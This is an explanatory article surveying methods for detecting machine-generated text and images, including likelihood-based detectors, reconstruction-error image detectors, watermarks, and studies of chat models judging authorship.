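A token with a probability of 0.1 has a log-probability of −2.30 whatever the alternatives, so plain log-probability can't show whether the token was surprising for its position. If ten tokens were equally likely, the expected log-probability would also be −2.30, so the token would be exactly as surprising as expected and add no evidence. If one other token had a probability of 0.9, the expected log-probability would be 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.33. The token's −2.30 is well below that, which counts as strong evidence that a human chose it.

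Bao and colleagues report that d is typically about 3 for machine texts and about 0 for human ones. Unrestricted draws from the scoring model would average 0 by construction, so a value of 3 means the text is more predictable than such draws. Cut-offs like those in the Grover experiment make text more predictable, and so does lowering the temperature, which favours the most probable tokens.

The new method processed the news texts in about 4 minutes, while DetectGPT took 22 hours. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.989 when each generator scored its own text. With two fixed surrogates, GPT-J to supply the alternatives and GPT-Neo to score them, the average was 0.968. Not having a copy of the generator therefore lowered the average by about 0.02, compared with about 0.08 for DetectGPT.

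Adding a second model can improve on using the copy alone. On GPT-Neo's own text, GPT-Neo alone scored 0.994, while GPT-J and GPT-Neo together scored 0.998. One possible reason is that a copy supplies only one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio, and a second model's probabilities may be a better reference for the other term than the copy's own.

### Closed models

The Fast-DetectGPT experiments had to use probabilities from surrogate models to detect text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's. The Fast-DetectGPT team suspected that the small surrogates' probabilities differed too much from GPT-4's, and developed Glimpse to approximate GPT-4's more closely.

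Glimpse can estimate the probabilities that a service leaves out. It can do this without having to match them to words, because Fast-DetectGPT's μ and σ depend only on the list of probabilities at each position. In the simplest version, each further probability is a fixed fraction λ of the one before, and Glimpse chooses λ so that all the probabilities at that position add up to 1. In the "President" example, the third name had a probability of 0.11, and 0.28 was left for all other tokens. Solving 0.11 × λ / (1 − λ) = 0.28 gives λ ≈ 0.72, so the fourth token gets about 0.08 and the fifth about 0.06.

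The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Bao and colleagues also tried a small neural network that matched real distributions more closely, but it detected text no better on average. Giving the unseen tokens a probability of zero, though, lowered the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931 in one comparison.

The *Glimpse* results don't show a consistent advantage for self-detection. GPT-4 seemed to have an advantage on its own text, scoring 0.965 against 0.941 for GPT-3.5 and 0.900 for the open surrogates, though the version that did the scoring may not have been the version that wrote the text. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-3.5 scored 0.977, almost the same as the 0.976 scored by Babbage, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters.

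### Small models and unknown sources

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues ran DetectGPT's test with 23 scoring models on text from 15 generators. On text by ChatGPT, whose probabilities they couldn't get, the best scoring model was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters and reached an AUROC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, from the same family but more than 50 times larger, reached 0.58. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, reached 0.45, so it ranked human text as more machine-like than ChatGPT's slightly more often than not.

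Partly trained models also detected other models' text better than fully trained ones did. For every model examined at several stages of its training, the final checkpoint was the worst detector.

These results are consistent with DetectGPT's. Generators were still the best detectors of their own text on average, although some partly trained substitutes beat GPT-J on GPT-J's text. OPT-125M, the best fully trained substitute, came within 0.07 of the generators on average. Substitutes from the generator's own model family also did somewhat better. On text by OPT-6.7B, the model itself scored 0.91, other OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89, and a GPT-2 model of OPT-125M's size scored 0.84.

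According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, a large model predicts human text well, so it gives that text a high probability. It gives text from other models, especially smaller ones, no higher a probability. A small model predicts human text badly, so machine text stands out from human text.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no detector can beat the full likelihood ratio, but most of these detectors use log p(x) with a makeshift reference for the human term, or with none. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out a surrogate model that works better than the generator itself. Replacing the generator with a surrogate lowers the average scores of both machine and human text. If the human average falls more, the gap between the two widens, and the surrogate can be the better detector.

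The best choice of detector depends mostly on whether the source is known. A copy is the natural choice for testing whether a particular model wrote the text, because the relevant p is that model's. For testing whether any machine wrote it, the relevant p is a mixture over every model the writer might have used. A copy of one model approximates most of that mixture poorly, and a small model with less specific predictions can approximate it better.

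A smaller model isn't always better at detecting text from an unknown source. With Glimpse and Fast-DetectGPT's measure, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.954 across text from five generators, while the much smaller Babbage averaged 0.919. Among open models, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo (paired with GPT-J) averaged 0.906, while the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged only 0.787. The ranking depends on the statistic and the particular model, not on size alone.

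### Chat models and missing prompts

A chat model generates each token from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the preceding text. A detector usually sees only the text, so even a perfect copy of the model can assign the tokens different probabilities. For example, an essay in the style of a pirate is improbable on its own but quite probable after a request for one.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, a different team from the one behind Fast-DetectGPT, tried to restore part of the prompt. Their method, EchoPrompt, puts the same general introduction before every text, telling the model that it is an AI assistant and that what follows is its answer to a user's request. A chat model scores the text after this introduction. The base model, the version from before the chat training, scores the text without it. The detector averages the difference:

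log p_chat(token | introduction, earlier text) − log p_base(token | earlier text).

EchoPrompt's comparison of a chat model with its base model has the form of the likelihood ratio, with the base model, which learned from mostly human text, in place of h. Using two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.956 over five test settings. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.896 with the same models. The closest competing method, which also compares a chat model with its base model, scored 0.949. The difference between these two methods was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where EchoPrompt detected 82% of machine texts and the other method detected 73%.

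Those are good figures, but with only 10 machine texts in 1,000, more than half of EchoPrompt's flags would still be false.

Older detection methods can fail badly. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared eight detectors with its own on three collections of human and AI text. All of the detectors used Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, alone or with its chat version. On the collection called HART, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.91. So did Binoculars, which compares how surprising a text is to one model with how surprising that model's predictions are to another. On GEN, which has text from eight generators, the two scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

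The failure on GEN occurs because the evidence is reversed for some generators, not because it is weak. Log-probability under Falcon-7B had an AUROC of 0.03 on text by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, meaning that nearly every machine text was less probable under Falcon-7B than nearly every human one. On text by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.78. Someone who knew which of the two models wrote a text could reverse the detection rule for the smaller one, but this isn't possible when the source is unknown.

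Tang and colleagues' new detector computes the probability of each token twice, once given the whole preceding text and once given only the token before it. It measures how much the longer context raises the log-probability, then subtracts the average rise expected under the scoring model at that position. Without the subtraction, AUROC on GEN falls from 0.94 to 0.58.

On average across the three collections, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 80% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 0.78 and 47% for the best earlier methods. The new method had a weakness too, catching only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts.

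So the strongest of these detectors relies on an unrelated model that was three years old at the time of the test. Fast-DetectGPT used the same Falcon model and scored half as high on GEN, which shows that a better statistic can matter more than a scoring model more closely related to the generator. The test doesn't show that copies would do worse, because Tang and colleagues scored all text with fixed models, whichever generator had written it.

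### Edited and paraphrased text

Early experiments found that edits weaken the signal. When Mitchell and colleagues had T5 replace nearly a quarter of each machine-written text, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8, but it kept falling with heavier revision. People now also use chat models to edit their own writing, which changes what a detector should report.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested this with 1,800 human texts and four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each human text, each model wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own text. The table shows the share of texts that two detectors flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%.

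| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the model | 91% | 94% |
| Written by the model, then rewritten by it | 78% | 83% |
| Written by a human, then rewritten by the model | 31% | 15% |

In the last row, the model chose the final wording, yet the detectors mostly classified the result as human. Rewriting keeps the human author's facts, names and order of ideas, which apparently make the text hard to predict even in the model's words. The 15% result might suit a teacher who permits help with grammar, but it would be a failure for a journal that forbids any generated wording.

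Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their detector on HART, which includes human drafts edited by AI and AI drafts made to sound more human by a model, a tool or a person. The detector's scores were better at distinguishing who wrote the draft (AUROC 0.89) than who produced the final wording (0.66). When both the human and AI drafts had been edited, the AUROC for the draft's author fell to 0.77.

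The type of edit also matters. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 66% of the unedited AI texts in another collection, DetectRL-X. It caught nearly 100% of the same texts after a model expanded them, but only 45% after a model polished them. Deleting some characters reduced the figure to 21%, so avoiding detection doesn't require a sophisticated tool.

### Choosing the threshold

Researchers set the thresholds behind most of these percentages with access to the test texts. A school or publisher has to set its threshold beforehand, and thresholds transfer poorly to other texts. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that the official Binoculars threshold flagged almost no AI text in the study's development data, so the study needed a new one. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 5% false positives on English text, but it wrongly flagged 12% of human texts in Spanish.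 They advise against judging misconduct without human review and evidence from outside the detector.

A developer is much better placed than a school to detect its own model's text, because it has the exact weights and may also have the prompts. "Fast-DetectGPT" (2023) pointed out that a detection service run by the developer would need little extra computation. The service would check whether the developer's model wrote a given text, which is the、task a copy of the model is best suited to. It would not help with text from another company's model, and a user could still weaken the signal by rewriting the answer.

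## Do image generators recognise their own pictures?

People use the word "deepfake" for both face-swapped video and wholly generated images, but a copy of the generator is suited to detecting only the generated images. In a face-swapped video, a network produces the face and software blends it into camera footage, so most of each frame comes from the camera. Detectors for these videos often look for signs of blending. A wholly generated image has no blending to detect, but every pixel comes from the generator, so it makes sense to test how closely a copy of the generator can reproduce the picture.

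Detectors built for face forgeries don't work well on generated images. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) tested two of them on pictures of bedrooms from eight generators in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. The two detectors averaged 57% and 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### The detector inside a GAN

The generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, is trained alongside its own detector, a second network called a discriminator that learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. In theory, the output of an ideal discriminator converts directly into the likelihood ratio, including the human term that a copy of a text generator can't supply.

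In practice, discriminators seem to be mediocre detectors. *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images* (Goebel, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) describes a quick test with CycleGAN, a GAN that converts between satellite photographs and maps. Its discriminator was right 80.4% of the time over the last 50 rounds of training. Purpose-built detectors often exceed 99% accuracy on CycleGAN images of the kind they trained on.

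The likely reason is that the generator is trained on the discriminator's output, so it learns to remove whatever evidence the discriminator relies on. *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) raised this concern about neural-network detectors in general, since a forger could build one into a discriminator and train the generator to evade it. A detector trained after the generator is finished doesn't have this problem. The 80.4% is also weak evidence about copies, because a discriminator has its own weights and never generates anything.

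According to *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021), each GAN architecture leaves its own regular pattern in its pictures, but detectors perform much worse in conditions less favourable than those in the laboratory.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators in the rest of this section are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, software mixes random noise into pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. The noisy version of a picture x₀ is

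x_t = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε,

where ε is the noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean picture remains.

This is slow when the network has to process every pixel. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and many other products therefore use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. An autoencoder does the compression. Its encoder turns pixels into a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. A typical encoder reduces a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 colour values, to 4,096 numbers. Developers train the autoencoder first, then the diffusion network on its latents. When a user requests a picture, the diffusion network produces a latent that determines what the picture shows, and the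 decoder adds the fine detail.

### Detection by reconstruction

Nobody can easily read off the probability of a picture from a diffusion model in the way that a language model's software adds up log-probabilities. Researchers instead measure how much a picture changes when the generator makes it again:

1. Encode the picture x, by finding the noise or the latent from which the generator would produce something close to it.
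2. Regenerate a picture R(x) from that noise or latent.
3. Measure the distance between the two, Δ(x) = d(x, R(x)). This is the reconstruction error, and a small one suggests that the generator made the picture.

Suppose a crude generator can only produce brightness values that are multiples of 10, and reconstruction moves each pixel to the nearest such value. A generated picture with pixels 120, 70 and 200 comes back unchanged, because the generator can produce those values. A photograph with pixels 123, 67 and 198 comes back as 120, 70 and 200, with errors of 3, 3 and 2. Real generators can produce a far wider range of pictures and don't reconstruct even their own perfectly, so the detector has to compare a small error with a somewhat larger one.

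*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023) uses this idea to test whether a particular model made a picture. It searches for the input that brings the model's output closest to the picture, and gives a theorem that the remaining error is lower for the model's own pictures than for others. The search is the hard part, because it may not find the input that reproduces the model's own picture, and because many generators also add random noise during generation. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) points out that the test works well only if a single threshold separates the errors of the model's own pictures from those of all other pictures, including other models'.

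### Full regeneration

DIRE, the method of Wang and colleagues, runs a diffusion model in reverse to turn a picture into noise, then forwards to regenerate the picture, with 20 steps each way. It subtracts one picture from the other pixel by pixel and gives the result to a classifier. Wang and colleagues used ADM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, for the reconstruction, and trained the classifier on 40,000 real photographs of bedrooms and 40,000 bedroom pictures generated by ADM.

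DIRE averaged 99.9% accuracy on bedroom pictures from eight diffusion models, compared with 91.6% for the best older detector, retrained on the same pictures. DIRE's accuracy was 90.2% on pictures of everyday objects and animals from a version of ADM trained on such subjects.

A copy of the generator apparently wasn't necessary, since accuracy was at least 99.7% on all eight generators, only one of which was ADM. Even a classifier trained on pictures from StyleGAN, which isn't a diffusion model, averaged 97.9% when ADM did the reconstruction. This is odd if the method works because a picture lies within the range of what ADM can generate.

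Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, may have found the explanation. They ran DIRE's published code and models on real photographs and pictures from seven latent diffusion models, and it labelled almost everything as generated. Its average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, was between 0.46 and 0.51, while guessing on an even mix would score about 0.5. They suspected that the DIRE team had stored the error images of real photographs as JPEGs, which lose some detail, and those of generated pictures as PNGs, which don't. A classifier trained on such files could score almost perfectly by recognising the file format. That would also explain DIRE's success with StyleGAN.

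### One step, or no diffusion at all

*LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces DIRE's full regeneration with a single step on the latent. It encodes the picture, adds known noise, and has the diffusion network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict that noise. The error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over four random draws. The method is about eight times faster than DIRE, which takes more than two seconds per picture. It also avoids errors that build up over many steps and are unrelated to the picture's origin.

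The LaRE² paper tested its method on GenImage, a collection of real photographs and pictures from eight generators. A separate classifier was trained on each generator's pictures and tested on all eight generators' pictures. LaRE² averaged 79.1% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for DIRE.

LaRE²'s classifier takes the picture as input along with the error, and uses the error to weight the picture's parts and features. The table shows what each component contributed when the classifier was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

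| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy on eight generators |
| --- | --- |
| Error only | 66.2% |
| Picture only | 73.1% |
| Both, simply joined together | 76.8% |
| Both, with the error guiding the analysis | 84.5% |

The classifier that used only the picture already scored 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output, so a copy of Stable Diffusion could not improve on that. Adding the error helped with other generators. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 94.6% on pictures by VQDM, another diffusion model, but only from 52.9% to 64.8% on Midjourney's. In this experiment, Stable Diffusion was probably useful as a general tool for measuring generated pictures, and its ability to recognise its own wasn't needed.

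AEROBLADE, the method of Ricker and colleagues, passes the picture through the encoder and decoder once, without using the diffusion network. It then measures the change with LPIPS, a distance based on how a vision network responds to the two pictures. The method requires a threshold but no classifier training. When the source is unknown, it tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest distance.

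The test used 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. With three autoencoders to choose from, AEROBLADE achieved an average precision of 0.992. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96% and nearly 100% of each generator's pictures. A classifier trained on 400,000 images did slightly better, detecting at least 99.9%.

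Ricker and colleagues also tried putting the diffusion network back in. One or two diffusion steps made almost no difference, and more steps made detection clearly worse, so the complete generator was a worse detector than its autoencoder alone.

AEROBLADE is less useful for plain images because it reconstructs areas such as a clear sky almost unchanged, whether a camera or a generator produced them. Most of the evidence is therefore in complex regions, and generated logos are hard to detect. Compression and blurring also damage the fine detail that the method measures. *Déjà VAE* (2026) combined AEROBLADE with another detector, and the combination wrongly flagged 17–18% of degraded real photographs as generated.

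The method can be useful for partly generated pictures, though. When Ricker and colleagues had Stable Diffusion fill in a rectangle within a real photograph, a map of the error showed that the rectangle had changed unusually little. A face swap could in principle show up the same way, if the defender had the network that made the face.

### The wrong autoencoder

*AEROBLADE* directly tests whether the detector needs the generator's own autoencoder. The table gives average precision for each autoencoder, with matching generator-autoencoder pairs in bold. Midjourney hasn't published its autoencoder.

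| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures | Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures | Kandinsky 2.1 pictures | Midjourney 5 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | **0.991** | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | **0.996** | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | **0.999** | 0.882 |

Using the matching autoencoder matters a great deal for Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, on which Kandinsky's autoencoder did little better than guessing. Using one from the same family didn't help much either. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder scored only 0.722 on version 1.5's pictures, compared with 0.879 on Kandinsky's.

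Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin (2024) report in *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* that Stable Diffusion 2 has the same encoder as version 1.4, which shares its whole autoencoder with version 1.5. The autoencoders of versions 1.5 and 2 therefore differ only in their decoders, so the drop from 0.991 to 0.722 must come from the decoder. This makes sense, because the decoder produces the final pixels.

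The Midjourney column shows that a defender doesn't always need the company's cooperation. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest error for 99.7% of Midjourney 5's pictures, so Ricker and colleagues concluded that Midjourney's autoencoder is probably similar.

### A component, not a model

According to Vesnin and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 share an autoencoder with DiT, a research model from Facebook that has a different kind of diffusion network. AEROBLADE can show that a picture came out of that autoencoder, but not which of the three models made it. It also can't distinguish Stable Diffusion's pictures from those of a copy whose diffusion network has been retrained but whose autoencoder is unchanged.

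Many products can share one autoencoder, so a method that recognises the autoencoder is convenient for checking whether a machine made a picture, but a poor basis for accusing a particular company or user. *AEDR* (2025) improves attribution by passing the picture through the autoencoder twice and dividing one reconstruction error by the other, which corrects for pictures that are easy to reconstruct whatever their source. It reports a 25.5% relative gain in accuracy over earlier methods, but it still can't separate two models whose autoencoders are identical.

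Another difficulty is that an autoencoder also leaves traces on real photographs that pass through it. Vesnin and colleagues used this to train a detector without any generated pictures. Their positive examples were a million pieces of real images passed through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. The detector is supposed to flag these pieces even though they still show what the original images showed. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine news photograph could presumably run it through a public autoencoder and circulate the result.

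Ricker and colleagues suggest that developers publish their autoencoders but keep private the diffusion networks, which are usually far more valuable. This would avoid much of the dispute over Grover, where publishing the detector meant publishing most of the generator.

### What the makers use

A developer can also train an ordinary classifier on its own generator's pictures. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports internal tests of one such classifier for DALL·E 3, the company's image generator at the time. The classifier flagged about 98% of DALL·E 3's pictures, fewer than about 0.5% of pictures not made by AI, and about 5–10% of pictures from other companies' generators.

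The classifier's task was to identify DALL·E 3 pictures, so the 5–10% of other generators' pictures it flags are false positives, and a lower rate would be better. If a set of 1,000 pictures had 10 from DALL·E 3, 100 from other generators and 890 from cameras, the classifier would flag about 10 of the DALL·E 3 pictures, 5 to 10 of those from other generators and 4 of those from cameras. Only 40–50% of its flags would be correct. The result also doesn't show that DALL·E 3 recognises its own work, since OpenAI doesn't describe the classifier as using any part of the generator.

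OpenAI now relies on signals that it plants in its pictures. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two: signed metadata that records where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Metadata carries more information but is easily lost, for example in a screenshot, while the watermark is more durable. The company's public verification tool looks for these signals, and if it finds none, the result is inconclusive. Planted signals can be much more reliable than accidental traces, and reading them doesn't require a copy of the generator, but they can't help identify a picture if the generator's developer or user left them out.

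### As generated pictures approach real ones

Reconstruction should get harder to use as generators improve. If a generator could produce every picture a camera can, reconstruction would change a photograph no more than it changes a generated picture.

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the part of a photograph that generators still reproduce badly is mainly its mid-frequency detail, which is finer than broad shapes and colours but coarser than the finest edges and noise. Their method, *FIRE*, filters this detail out of a picture and compares the reconstruction errors before and after. The error falls noticeably for a real photograph but less for a generated picture, which has less of this detail to remove. A classifier then uses the two error maps to decide whether the picture is real or generated.

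All the reconstruction methods had an AUROC of about 0.99 or more on the collection of pictures that Wang and colleagues built for DIRE. Chu and colleagues then tested the methods on pictures from five newer generators, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney and SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. FIRE and DIRE, both trained on DALL·E 3's pictures, averaged 0.72 and 0.52. AEROBLADE, which needs no training, averaged 0.53.

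Better generators may not be the main reason for that collapse. Vesnin and colleagues list SDXL and Kandinsky 3, two of the five, as having their own autoencoders, so the three autoencoders AEROBLADE usually uses wouldn't match them. Chu and colleagues also shrank every picture to 256 pixels along its shorter side, which probably removed much of the fine detail that AEROBLADE measures.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) model the problem mathematically in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*. They treat reconstruction as a move to the nearest picture the generator can produce, plus a disturbance δ from the reconstruction process. A generated picture is already one the generator can produce, so its error is just the size of δ. A photograph's error also includes its distance from the nearest such picture. With a good generator, this distance is so small that δ obscures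 it.

Their remedy is to reconstruct the reconstruction as well. If x′ is the first reconstruction and x″ the second, they compute

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|.

The second term estimates δ, since x′ came from the generator. The table uses invented brightness values for single pixels. In this example, a photograph lies 1 unit outside the generator's range, and the disturbance varies from place to place.

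| | Photograph, δ = 5 | Generated, δ = 5 | Photograph, δ = 20 | Generated, δ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First error | 4 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Second error | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Difference | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first error mostly shows which pixels are hard to reconstruct. The difference separates the photograph from the generated picture in both places if δ is about the same in both rounds.

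The detector uses one classifier for the first error and another for the difference, and labels a picture real only if both classifiers do. When trained on pictures from Kandinsky 3, it averaged 94.6% accuracy against 93.0% for DIRE, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. The improvements of around 20–30% that Qi and colleagues describe are the share of DIRE's mistakes that the new method avoids.

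A smaller experiment in the same paper reconstructed all images with a version of ADM trained on bedrooms. On bedroom images from that same ADM, the plain error gave 84.0% accuracy and the difference alone gave 69.0%. On bedroom images from PNDM, a different diffusion model, the plain error gave 67.5% and the difference alone gave 81.5%. So the plain error worked better when the detector had an exact copy of the generator, and the correction was most useful when it didn't.

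It's hard to say how much plain reconstruction error has weakened, because the published scores conflict. Chu's team and Qi's team both trained DIRE on web photographs and Kandinsky 3 pictures, then tested it on Kandinsky 3. Chu's team got an AUROC of 0.55, while Qi's got 100% accuracy. Chu's team randomly blurred, compressed and otherwise altered its pictures, which may have removed differences in file format or quality that a classifier could use.

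Some comparisons probably understate AEROBLADE's accuracy because they use an unsuitable threshold. Qi and colleagues applied a fixed threshold of 0.5 to all the older methods, which suits a classifier's probability, but AEROBLADE measures a distance between two pictures. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), AEROBLADE scores exactly 50.0% on all ten generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to OpenAI's GPT Image-2. Ricker and colleagues had found nearly perfect separation for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so a bad threshold probably gave every picture the same label.

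### How far the parallel with text goes

The text and image methods both have to correct for simplicity. A simple text has a high log-probability and a plain picture has a low reconstruction error, regardless of who or what made them. DetectGPT corrects for this with rewritten texts. Qi and colleagues use a second reconstruction, and suggest that their approach could extend to generated text.

But the two measurements use different parts of a generator. A language model's probabilities depend on the words in a text, and therefore on much of what the text says. AEROBLADE doesn't use the network that determines what a picture shows. It would give a low error to a picture that Stable Diffusion was extremely unlikely to produce, as long as its decoder had generated the pixels.

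For AEROBLADE, a copy therefore only needs the same autoencoder as the generator. A model that has it works as well as the generator itself, however different the rest of the model is, while a closely related model with a new decoder may be nearly useless. DetectGPT, by contrast, still worked fairly well when GPT-Neo was used in place of GPT-J.

The image detector also has the practical advantage of not needing the user's prompt. An autoencoder takes no prompt. LaRE² uses a diffusion network that does need one, but it reached 84.5% accuracy with the prompt "a photo" for every picture, and naming the subject raised that only to 85.9%.

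## Can a chat model recognise its own writing when asked?

Someone with only a chat window can't measure log-probabilities or reconstruction errors, but can ask the model where a text came from. The model calculates the probability of each token as it reads the text, but the software normally discards these numbers.

The probabilities a chat model assigns to a text can influence its answer only if its hidden states keep some trace of how well the text matched its predictions, and if the model has learned to connect that trace with questions about authorship. To answer "yes" or "no", the model also needs a sensible threshold, which a person would choose for an ordinary detector.

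A model can find a text predictable without claiming to have written it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence. Llama had memorised them and predicted their words very confidently, but it almost never claimed to have written them.

The wording of the question matters too. A model can answer "did a machine write this?" from general knowledge of how AI text tends to read. To answer "did you write this?", it also has to tell its own text from other models' text.

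### "Did a machine write this?"

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, from September 2026, tested 15 chat models as both writers and detectors. The researchers took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and gave every model 1,000 prompts that matched the human texts in topic and style. This produced 15,000 machine texts, most of them 150 to 300 words long. Every model then judged all 16,000 texts, labelling each one "human" or "machine" and explaining why, which gave 233,428 usable judgements.

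| Detectors | Average F1 (out of 100) | Machine texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 models from 2023 to early 2024, such as GPT-3.5 | 22.8 | 82–84% | 13.0% |
| 5 models from 2024–25, such as GPT-4o | 52.5 | 40–48% | 36.5% |
| 8 models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 | 93.1 | 6–13% | 3.6% |

The oldest models called nearly every text human-written. The middle group often mistook human texts for machine texts and the reverse, and its average F1 was lower than the 67 that a detector would get by calling every text machine-written. The 2026 models did very well, though the conditions were favourable. Nobody had edited the machine texts, and the human texts had been public since 2024, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

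The eight 2026 models detected their own texts about as well as one another's, with an average F1 of 90.1 on their own and 90.4 on the others'. If familiarity helped, they should have scored higher on their own. Each model judged the same human texts in both cases, so the difference between its scores depends only on how many machine texts it caught.

The averages hide differences between models. Four of the 15 did significantly better on their own texts than on those of other models from the same period: MiMo V2.5 Pro by 8.0 F1 points, Llama 3.3 70B by 3.0, Qwen3.6 Max by 1.9 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.9. Three did significantly worse: DeepSeek-V3 by 11.2 points, GLM-5.1 by 8.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.4.

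Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, but it scored lowest on its own texts, with an F1 of 93.9 compared with at least 98.6 on every other model's texts. It missed about 11% of its own texts and less than 3% of any other model's. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6 Max all caught Gemini's texts better than Gemini did. One possible reason is that what a model has learned about natural human prose shapes both what it writes and what it classifies as human. But only three of the 15 models did worse on their own texts, which suggests that this isn't a general rule.

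The explanations suggest that the models relied on common ideas about AI writing. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled its own short essay on the ideal gas law as machine-written, citing its polish, generic wording and predictable paragraphs. Such ideas can support either answer. Given a GPT-3.5 text on medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 took its detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took its smooth transitions and even tone as signs of a machine. A model may invent its explanation after choosing an answer, so these explanations are only weak evidence of what determined the choice.

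### The earlier finding of a self-detection advantage

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, had tested six models on the same human texts, with a similar instruction, and found that models detected their own texts better than other models' texts. Five of the six scored highest on their own output. The average F1 was 65.2 on a model's own texts and 58.5 on the others'.

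The 2026 paper, which shares five of its authors with the earlier one, says that the earlier results are "likely accidental or contain errors". Ji and colleagues didn't report significance tests for this comparison, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the average advantage of almost seven points. Each of their scores comes from about 2,000 texts, so random variation would usually shift it by only a point or two.

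The table gives F1 scores for the three models that appear in both studies under the same or nearly the same name. For 2026, "others" means the other models of the same generation.

| Detector | 2025, own texts | 2025, others' texts | 2026, own texts | 2026, others' texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 63.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 58.1 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 68.2 | 63.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

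GPT-4o's advantage disappeared and Llama's shrank from ten points to three. Qwen's scores fell sharply in the 2026 study because it called almost every text human. The two studies may have used different versions of Qwen. The 2025 paper lists Qwen2-72B, while the 2026 paper lists Qwen2.5-72B among its models but Qwen2-72B in its results. The instruction also changed slightly, from requesting a "clear judgment" to requiring exactly one of two words. Whatever the cause, a model's default answer can evidently affect its score far more than who wrote the text.

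The generated texts may also differ. In 2026 the researchers told every model to write plain prose without headings, lists or Markdown (a simple formatting code). If the 2025 texts contained such formatting, a model could have recognised its own writing by the layout.

The newer study is the better guide to current models because it covers more of them, compares models of similar age and tests for significance. It shows that the 2025 advantage isn't general, but not that it was an error.

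### "Did you write this?"

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models then read every text and answered two questions: whether they had written it, and which of the ten models had.

Average accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. This sounds respectable, but a model had written only one in ten of the texts it judged, so it could get 90% by always answering "no". Suppose a model recognises nothing and says "yes" at random a fraction q of the time. Its accuracy is then

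0.1 × q + 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

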